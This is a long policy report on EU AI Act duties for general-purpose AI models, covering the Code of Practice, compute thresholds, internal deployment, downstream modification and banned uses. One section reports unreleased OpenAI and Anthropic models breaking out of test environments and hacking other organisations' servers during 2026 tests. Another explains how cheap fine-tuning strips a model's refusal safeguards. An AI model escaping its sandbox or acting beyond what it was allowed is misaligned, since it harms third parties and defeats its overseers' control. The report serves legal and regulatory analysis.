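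The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold its parameters. A thief who copied the parameters could remove the safeguards and run the model without any monitoring. Protecting a model from theft makes little sense if anyone can download it, and the Code exempts models from this duty if they are less capable than one whose parameters are already public. An open-weight model with systemic risk remains subject to the other duties. These are harder for its developer to meet, because it cannot recall downloaded copies or directly observe how people use them.

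### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, according to Euronews (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The number may be lower because signatories can withdraw at any time. Several signatories, such as LINAGORA and Pleias, are European companies much smaller than the American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

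Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, the company argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright.

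A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs, but the European Commission supervises it differently. The Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code. A company that has not signed has to report its own measures to the AI Office, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may treat a signatory's efforts as a reason to reduce a fine.

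A developer that rejects the Code can use different methods, but the AI Office is likely to ask why they are as good as the Code's. The Commission can also give the Code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation.

The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the next review should come by July 2027. Signatories can decide whether to sign each new version. This gives them some leverage over its content, since some might refuse to sign a much stricter version.

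### Is 10^25 FLOP still the right threshold?

ai-act-law.eu reproduces a provision that requires the Commission to change the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The number dates from 2023, when few models were anywhere near it. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

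Nobody outside the Commission knows exactly how many have done so. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reported 12 notable models in April 2026. A month later, the consultancy's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, again citing Epoch AI. Developers are unlikely to have released some twenty such models in a month, so the two figures probably measure different things.

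Such counts also rely on estimates, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have been the largest contributor to recent gains in capability.

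*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate had held for the three years since negotiators agreed on the Act, 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold, would now achieve what would have taken 216 times as much (6^3), or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, in December 2023. On this rough extrapolation, a developer could stay below the threshold with a model far more capable than any that existed when the EU chose it.

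Critics have mostly complained of the opposite, that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, also supported a revision. The case for revising it is that a model can use more than 10^25 FLOP in training and still be unremarkable by current standards, yet its developer has to meet the full duties until it persuades the Commission otherwise.

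Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against simply raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. That would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though some of them were among the best in the world. The Commission could still designate them one by one, but it would first have to find out about them and show that they met the criteria. At present the developer has to notify the Commission, so the AI Office learns the model's actual training compute instead of relying on outside estimates.

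A test based on capabilities would fit the legal definition better, and the Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks. It would not solve every problem, because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones at the time, while many dangers do not depend on that comparison. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's working groups, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of models that the Safety and Security chapter covers. A new model with the same abilities would now be well behind the frontier, and its developer could argue that it did not belong in the upper tier, even though any help it could give to someone planning an attack would be as useful as before.

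The Commission has been slow to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, and in November Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still gave it as 10^25 FLOP. The work on criteria may prove more urgent than revising the threshold, because as algorithms improve, more of the models that matter could fall below any compute threshold. The Commission would then have to identify them by what they can do.

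## Do the rules cover a model that has not been released?

It is unclear how far the AI Act covers a general-purpose model that its developer only tests or uses in-house. This matters because companies can keep their strongest models in-house for a long time before releasing them, and some are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. In the summer of 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and the European Commission had to start deciding whether the Act applied.

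### The incidents of summer 2026

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended for the public. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the attack.

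On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. Foo does not describe the Claude models as unreleased, so some or all may already have been on sale.

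The legal question is much easier for a model that is already on the market. The Act's exclusions for testing and prototypes apply only before a model is placed on the market, so a developer cannot use them for later tests. The dispute is mainly about the prototype because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been on the market already, although MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, refers to "unreleased models" in the plural.

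### The argument that unreleased models are outside the Act

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI models or systems before they are placed on the market or put into service. A security evaluation of a prototype is testing in the ordinary sense of the word.

The definition of a general-purpose model also suggests that the rules do not cover an unreleased model, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI can therefore argue that the prototype, however capable, was not legally a general-purpose AI model. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads this exclusion as covering only models used *solely* for such purposes. Recital 97 supports that reading because it refers to a "sole purpose", but the article itself does not contain the word "sole". The difference would matter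 for a model that a company studies in its laboratory and also uses for routine office work.

The Act also treats models and systems differently. An AI system can fall under the Act when a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The legislators did not extend "putting into service" to models, which suggests that they meant to exclude internal use.

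Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that, under the definitions, only a company that has placed a model on the market is its provider, so duties such as evaluation and incident reporting seem to apply only after release. Zhang thinks this gap arose because the drafters had a finished, static model in mind.

### The argument that some of them are covered

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition fits a planned trial, such as letting a hospital try out diagnostic software, much better than it fits a model that breaks out of a test its developer meant to keep closed, even if the model then attacks a real company's servers.

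A stronger argument concerns internal use. Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the European Commission considers in its guidelines that a model is on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that either are essential for a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU.

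The Commission's reasoning is open to challenge. An exemption for some internal uses does not necessarily mean that the Act covers all the others, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article lacks. The Commission can reply that the exemption would be pointless if the Act never covered internal use.

Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, offers another argument. Employees usually use a model as part of a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files. A developer that supplies such an agent to its own staff in the EU has arguably put it into service there. The model would then be on the market too, since recital 97 treats it as supplied together with the developer's own system.

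On this view, the Act could start to apply when engineers in a Dublin office begin using the agent. It's less clear that the Act would apply if only staff in San Francisco used it, and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody knows how the courts will interpret "in the Union".

Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any business use of a model in the EU is a commercial activity and therefore places the model on the market, even if the company sells nothing. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". It would also remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

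California's Senate Bill 53 addresses unreleased models more directly than EU law does, by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

### Can the duties reach back before release?

Even if the Act applies only to models that reach the market, a provider's duties may cover what it did before then. According to recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, so the internal tests that follow are included. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, expressly covers development before release. Signatories also commit to continue developing or using a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable.

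On a narrow reading, a developer could be in a better legal position if it never released its most dangerous model, which is an odd result for rules on systemic risk. Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly in March and the model escapes. If the developer releases the model in June, it becomes the provider, and the AI Office can ask why the risk assessment in March was so poor. If the developer instead scraps the model in April, or keeps it for internal use only, it never becomes the provider and, on this reading, never owed the duties.

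The Commission could close part of this gap because it counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, and this also covers work done before release. If OpenAI's prototype came from the same run as a model already on sale, the Commission could treat it as a version of that model. The duties would then have applied during the tests, whatever OpenAI planned to do with the prototype.

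The answer here depends on the model's origin, so OpenAI's statement that it never intended to release the prototype does not settle the question. The AI Office can ask OpenAI about the training run. OpenAI could still object that the Act excludes prototypes and that non-binding guidelines cannot change this. If the prototype had its own pre-training run, the Commission would have to rely on the arguments about internal use.

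### Three cases

The table applies the two main readings to models that their developer has not released.

| Use of the model | If only release counts | If some internal use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a laboratory experiment | Not covered | Not covered |
| Internally, to write a commercial product's code | Not covered | Covered if this work is essential for the product |
| In a test from which it escapes | Not covered | Arguably covered if the test affects the rights of people in the EU |

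**The laboratory experiment** is the easiest case. Suppose a small team trains a model on isolated computers to study why models hide their mistakes, publishes the results and deletes the model. Article 2(8) excludes this work from the Act, and Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research, which argues for covering internal use, accepts that experiments before any deployment do not by themselves make the Act apply. The Act could apply if the team started from a model that its company already sells, because the Commission might then treat the experiment as part of that model's lifecycle.

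**The coding model** is a harder case. A developer might keep its best model in-house and use it to write the software for a chatbot that it sells in Europe. On the narrow reading, the chatbot's customers receive the software and the use of a different model, but not the model that wrote the code. On the Commission's reading, the answer depends on whether the internal work is essential for providing the chatbot.

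The developer could argue that the model merely saves time, because its engineers could write the code themselves. That would be a good argument if its staff only occasionally asked the model for help, but a poor one if the company could no longer maintain its product without it. The guidelines do not say how dependent a company has to be for the rules to apply.

The answer is even less certain if the model helps build the next model rather than a product. Andrš points out that AI companies already say their systems are heavily involved in AI research and development. A developer might call this research and claim the exclusion, while the Commission might call it an essential step towards the next commercial product. The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a broad research exclusion would leave out one of the internal uses that most need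 assessment.

**The escaped model** is the case the Commission actually faces. On the narrow reading, an escape is an accident during testing, the developer has not supplied the model to anyone, and a break-in is not a commercial activity. On the broader reading, the Commission could argue that the test was an internal process that affected people's rights, for example if the model accessed personal data about people in the EU. That argument would be much weaker if the model reached only technical files on a server outside the EU.

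Even if the escape counted as placing the model on the market, the duties would begin only then, too late to require the risk assessment and security that might have prevented it. The lifecycle argument fits the problem better because it concerns the developer's conduct before the escape, but it requires a link to a model on the market.

The uncertainty also affects incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty might well not cover an incident that involved only an unreleased prototype.

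The law is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to trigger the duty to report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article reported in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

### What the Commission and its critics say

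In September the Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. The Act may therefore apply, but developers cannot tell from this answer which tests it covers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the answer "not enough for legal certainty" and asked the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible.

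Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models, but would need updating if the exclusion covers models that escape. Lagodinsky believes the risk arises when the technology becomes available, which can be before its launch. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason to reject the narrow reading if the text allows another one, but it does not show that the text allows one.

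Several lawyers take the opposite view and consider testing to be outside the Act's reach because of the research exclusion (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models after recent advances, particularly in cybersecurity.

The Commission does not seem to have clarified its interpretation since September. On 9 October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's scientific panel that the AI Office's first requests for information covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said that AI must remain under human control and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. She did not explain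 on either occasion when a test falls outside the exclusion.

The Commission's later questions suggest what it considers relevant. In November, according to Uuk, a spokesperson said the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. Effects in the EU would support the argument about people's rights, and the questions about risk assessment fit the lifecycle argument.

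*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Bloomberg's sources said the investigations could open that month or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

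The Commission could most easily build a case on poor risk assessment around GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the market when it took part in the attack. The Commission could then avoid deciding whether the Act covers a prototype that has no connection to any released model. If it does include such a prototype in its case and the developer challenges the decision, the EU courts may have to interpret the exclusion for the first time.

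## Which duties pass to a company that builds on another's model?

Under the AI Act, a company that builds someone else's model into its product unchanged does not become responsible for the model, and a company that trains the model further rarely does. But a company that puts a finished product to a sensitive new use can become responsible for the entire product, even if it hasn't changed any code.

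### Building a model into a product

As the European Commission interprets the AI Act in its guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer that supplies a model in the EU remains the model's provider when another company integrates it into an application, and that company becomes the application's provider. A start-up that sells a legal research tool built on Claude, for example, does not have to publish a summary of Claude's training data, because that duty stays with Anthropic. The main exception is a model whose developer has validly excluded it from the EU market.

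The start-up will probably add instructions, filters and a connection to a database of judgments. These change what the product does but not the model's parameters, so they are part of the application.

### Retraining a model

Many companies also fine-tune a model, training it on additional data to improve its performance on a particular task. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for the fine-tuned model. A recital mentions that modifying an existing model may produce a new one, but it does not explain when the company that modifies it becomes a provider.

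In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission drew this approach from product safety law, under which a product can count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

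Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a software company retrains it on another 10 billion. The usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, gives:

Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Retraining: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The retraining took about 0.07% of the original computing, far below a third. The number of parameters is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and the company only has to compare the amounts of data. It would become the model's provider if it used more than five trillion tokens, 500 times as many as it did. The ten billion tokens it used are already equivalent to about ten million job applications of 750 words each.

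The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. With a fixed threshold, companies that modify large models would have become providers after much less retraining than companies that modify small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

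A modifier may not know how much computing the developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it should use a third of a legal threshold instead:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model

These substitutes are almost always stricter than the real figure, because most models in each group took more computing to train than the group's threshold. In the example, the software company would reach the substitute threshold with about 80 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the real figure.

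The Commission also counts computing differently for the two groups. For an ordinary model, it counts only computing that directly updates the parameters. For a model that poses systemic risk, it also counts other computing, such as that used to generate non-public synthetic training data.

When a customer uploads data and the model is fine-tuned on the developer's computers, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says that who controls the model's parameters may be an important factor. A customer who never receives the parameters has a good argument that the developer made the modification. Orrick notes that the one-third test does not apply to developers that modify their own models.

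A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. It also needs an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the other duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

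### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

Computing power is a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, using a small part of the total computing, and someone who has the parameters can often undo this with little computing. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on a thousand harmful requests with full answers, each 500 tokens long, would take about 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP, or one thirty-millionth of the computing used in its original training. A thousand examples might not be enough for every model, but even a hundred times as many would take far less than a third of the original computing.

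The Commission could still treat someone who removed the refusals from a model with systemic risk as the provider of the modified model. The one-third test is only an indication, and a model's systemic risk arguably changes significantly when it stops refusing to help with weapons. The modifier could reply that the Commission published a number so that small developers could tell whether they count as providers. It would also be odd for a hobbyist who uploaded an "uncensored" version to have the same risk-assessment and incident-reporting duties as OpenAI.

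The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer should deal with small, predictable modifications to its model. In the Commission's view, safeguards do not stop a model from posing systemic risk, so removing them exposes a risk that the developer already had to manage. And if whoever makes a large modification takes over these duties because the developer could not foresee it, the developer should have to plan for small modifications that it can foresee. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The reasoning does not extend to models below the systemic-risk tier, because neither their developers nor people who make small changes to them have to assess systemic risks.

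There is another gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total passes the threshold for systemic risk, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce the parameters a model inherits. But the second company used only a sixth of the original amount, so the one-third test would not make it the provider. The Commission would have to argue that the change was significant anyway in order to treat the company as one.

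### Taking over a finished system

Different rules apply to AI systems. Article 25 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, can make a distributor, importer, deployer or any other company the provider of a high-risk system. This happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies involved can allocate the duties differently by contract
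- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules before it goes on the market. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on computing power, so rewriting a few lines of instructions could qualify, while a large retraining that the provider had planned and assessed might not. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

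A company can change an AI system's purpose without any technical work. Suppose an employer gives its staff a general writing assistant and makes it standard practice to rank job applicants with it. If the assistant was not high-risk before, the employer has probably become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and would have to carry out an assessment designed for software makers. The Act does not specify how regular the new use has to be, so the employer's position is less clear if one manager pastes in a few CVs.

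The assistant's original maker is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Under the adopted text of the AI Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original maker has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

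It may also be unclear whether the assistant was already high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission proposes to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless their providers exclude high-risk uses. The exclusion has to be consistent across the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms will not help if other materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

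A maker that convincingly excludes high-risk uses therefore keeps its product out of the high-risk category and does not have to help customers who ignore the exclusion. An employer that ranks applicants with the product anyway takes on all the provider's duties without any right to the maker's documents. If the exclusion is unconvincing, the maker may be the provider of a high-risk system and the employer an ordinary deployer. Employers would benefit from reading the terms before they use a general assistant to assess job applications.

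### The recruitment tool

The recruitment tool from the start of this report involves a Californian model developer, a software company in Lyon and a Polish supermarket chain. The table shows the duties each would have once the high-risk rules for recruitment apply in December 2027.

| | Model developer | Tool maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role | Provider of the model | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer |
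| Before use | Documents the model, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a training-data summary | Assesses and tests the tool and shows that it meets the high-risk rules | Tells workers and their representatives, and assigns competent people to oversee the tool |
| Information for others | Describes the model's capabilities and limits to the tool maker | Gives the employer instructions for use | Tells applicants about the tool's role and explains decisions on request |
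| During use | Keeps its documents up to date | Monitors how the tool performs | Follows the instructions, checks that the data it enters are suitable and keeps logs for at least six months |
| If the tool proves dangerous | Has to report serious incidents only if its model poses systemic risk | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the tool and informs the authorities | Stops using it and informs the tool maker and the authorities |

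If the Lyon company retrains the model on old job applications, it will almost certainly use less than a third of the computing used to train the original, so the Californian developer remains the model's provider. But the high-risk rules on data quality for the company's tool can then apply to those applications. If they reflect years of biased hiring, the company has to deal with that, even though the retraining used very little computing by the standards of the model rules.

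If a staffing agency then sells the tool under its own brand, the agency becomes the provider, unless its contract with the Lyon company leaves the provider's duties with that company. Suppose instead that the Lyon company planned for a recruiter to review every applicant, but the supermarket reprograms the tool to reject the bottom half automatically. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the supermarket the provider of the version it uses.

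### What the tool maker cannot find out

The Lyon company has to show that its tool is accurate, robust and properly documented, even though the tool's most important part, the model, comes from California. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a bank's software and compliance teams in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their example is a recruitment tool that uses another company's model without retraining it. The tool extracts information from CVs, scores how well each applicant fits the job and produces a shortlist for a recruiter. The researchers turned the Act's technical requirements for such a tool into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions.

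A tool maker can answer many of the questions by testing its own product. It can delete a detail from a CV and see whether the score changes, or submit invented applicants who differ only in their name or native language. If the model is open, the tool maker can also analyse which features of a CV influenced a score.

A company that builds on a closed model depends on the developer's documents for much of its information about the model. Punzi and colleagues say that downstream providers receive high-level information, a subset of what the AI Office can request. The missing information includes details of the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The Code of Practice largely keeps the same division, so in their view it does not close the gap.

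The developer can also replace the model with a new version after the tool maker has finished its assessment, and the same CV may then get a different score. The tool maker can monitor scores, track versions and have a fallback ready, but it cannot inspect the changes inside a closed model.

Punzi and colleagues analysed the law and worked through a simplified example. They did not measure how often missing information prevents companies from complying, and they leave testing the checklist with users to future research. Missing information is probably less of a problem for detecting discrimination than for explaining individual decisions. Without knowing anything about the training data, a company can discover that its tool ranks women lower and refuse to sell it until this is fixed, but it is much harder to explain why the tool ranked one particular woman forty-third.

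That difficulty passes down the chain. An applicant can ask the supermarket for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The supermarket then has to ask the company in Lyon, which may have to ask the one in California.

### What contracts can repair

To close the gap, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The AI Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplied parts, which makes it clear that the Californian developer must make such an agreement with the Lyon company.

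A good contract could give the Lyon company the results of the developer's bias tests and the access it needs to run its own. It could also require the developer to give several months' notice before retiring a version. The cooperation duties in Article 25(2) are a useful model for the contract, especially the disclosure of known failures. They don't apply directly here, because the Lyon company made its own system rather than taking over an existing one. The developer may also need information from the Lyon company. Orrick suggests that developers consider what to add to their licences about modifications, for example to obtain information about performance.

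The Lyon company cannot obtain by contract information that the developer does not have. The developer may be unable to explain why its model preferred one CV to another, and it has never tested the model inside the Lyon company's tool. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that some risks from agents arise only from a particular combination of model, tools and setting, so the model's developer cannot fully anticipate them. Even with a contract, the Lyon company remains answerable to the authorities as provider of the tool, although it might be able to recover some of its losses from the developer.

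Small companies may struggle to get good terms. Punzi and colleagues say that model developers have technical knowledge, resources and bargaining power that downstream companies typically cannot match. They present no evidence on actual negotiations, but the claim is plausible, since a company with ten employees is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to rewrite its standard terms. The small company can point out that the duty to reach an agreement applies to both sides. But Article 25 requires the agreement to cover only what the provider needs to comply, and the two sides may disagree about what that is.

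The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, free of charge, that would give small companies a starting point. It had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. The provision on these terms mentions tools, services, components and processes but, unlike the amended duty to make a contract, does not expressly mention models. That probably makes little difference, since a model can be a component. In the meantime, companies can borrow from clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public purchasers of AI, or from sample clauses by the Society for Computers and Law.

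Besides negotiating, a small company can choose a developer that offers better information, or an open model that it can examine and keep unchanged. It can also complain to the AI Office if it suspects a model provider is breaking the rules, which costs much less than suing a supplier it depends on.

Article 25(4) exempts the makers of free and open-source tools from the duty to make a written agreement, but not the makers of open-source general-purpose models. The developer of such a model may therefore have to agree in writing on the information that downstream providers need, even if it is exempt from writing documentation for them. It may not know who has downloaded its model. A standard licence might count as a written agreement, but licences seldom contain the information that a recruitment company needs.

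### Agents that choose their own tools

The Act's division of duties works best when a company knows what its product consists of. An AI recruitment agent might rank applicants, arrange interviews through a calendar program and email the people it rejects. Nannini and colleagues classify such an agent as high-risk. The agent relies on other companies' software at almost every step. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of this software are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act therefore covers them mainly through the contracts that Article 25(4) requires, and open-source tools are exempt from that requirement.

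Companies can sign a contract only if they know about each other beforehand. Suppose the Lyon company turns its tool into an agent that can look for services on the internet. The agent receives a CV in Portuguese, finds a translation website and uses it. The website mistranslates a nursing qualification, and a well-qualified applicant ends up near the bottom of the list. Nobody at the company had heard of the website, so there was no agreement with its owner.

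The Lyon company is still the provider, and it seems fair to hold it responsible for the ranking because it decided to let the agent choose. It could avoid the problem by limiting the agent to a list of approved tools whose makers have signed contracts. Software outside the model should enforce the limit by blocking all other tools, since a model may fail to follow an instruction. This makes the agent less flexible, which matters if customers are paying for an agent that can cope with the unexpected.

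Nannini and colleagues think that the provider's most basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A provider cannot complete this list in advance if the agent is free to find new tools. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This would not rule out all recruitment agents, but it is a strong reason to limit which tools they can use and to record every step.

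Changes in an agent's behaviour also make substantial modification harder to identify. If the provider foresaw that the agent would learn from recruiters' feedback and assessed the consequences, the learning is probably part of the original system. If the agent begins to do something the provider never considered, the system may need a new assessment. Article 25 transfers responsibility to a company that makes a modification, so the original provider seems to remain responsible for changes that arise from the agent's own operation. That reasoning would not apply if the supermarket itself changed the agent, for example by connecting it to a new source of data such as applicants' social media accounts.

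The hardest case is an agent that takes on a high-risk task nobody asked it to do. A supermarket manager might tell a general office agent to fill three cashier jobs, and the agent might then score all the applicants and invite the top ten to interview. If the agent's maker did not properly exclude recruitment, the maker may already be the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's draft guidelines. If the maker did properly exclude it, the authorities could argue that the supermarket changed the agent's purpose by giving it the task. The supermarket could reply that it asked the agent to fill the jobs, not to rank applicants.

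Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, because several companies influence what an agent does and none of them sees the whole. They suggest that one body, such as the AI Office, collect the information that companies already report under the Act. That would help authorities spot failures that recur across products, but it would not settle who was responsible for the cashiers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance by early 2026 specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour during use.

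## What must the maker of an AI application do, and who pays if it causes harm?

The AI Act regulates applications according to their use. It bans a few uses, requires some applications to be identified as AI, and sets detailed requirements for those in sensitive areas. A company that breaks these rules can face a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The main EU law on compensation is a new directive on defective products, which covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026.

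### Banned practices

Eight bans in Article 5 of the Act have applied since 2 February 2025. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, it is illegal to use AI to:

- manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit someone's age, disability or poverty with the same effect
- score people on their social behaviour and treat them unjustifiably badly as a result
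- predict that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality
- collect face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a facial recognition database
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identify people live in public places for law enforcement, apart from exceptions such as a search for a kidnapping victim

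Some of these bans depend more on the setting than on the technology. A phone company may not use software that detects anger in the voices of its call-centre staff, but it may use the same software on customers if it tells them and the software meets the high-risk rules once these apply.

The AI Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, even if entirely synthetic. (The European Commission's list of nine bans presumably counts these two as one.) The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in its recitals that such systems had become widely used, especially "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs.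 xAI's chatbot Grok was the best-known case.

A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system for this purpose. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without making significant technical changes to the system. A general image generator can therefore be illegal even if its terms of use forbid such material.

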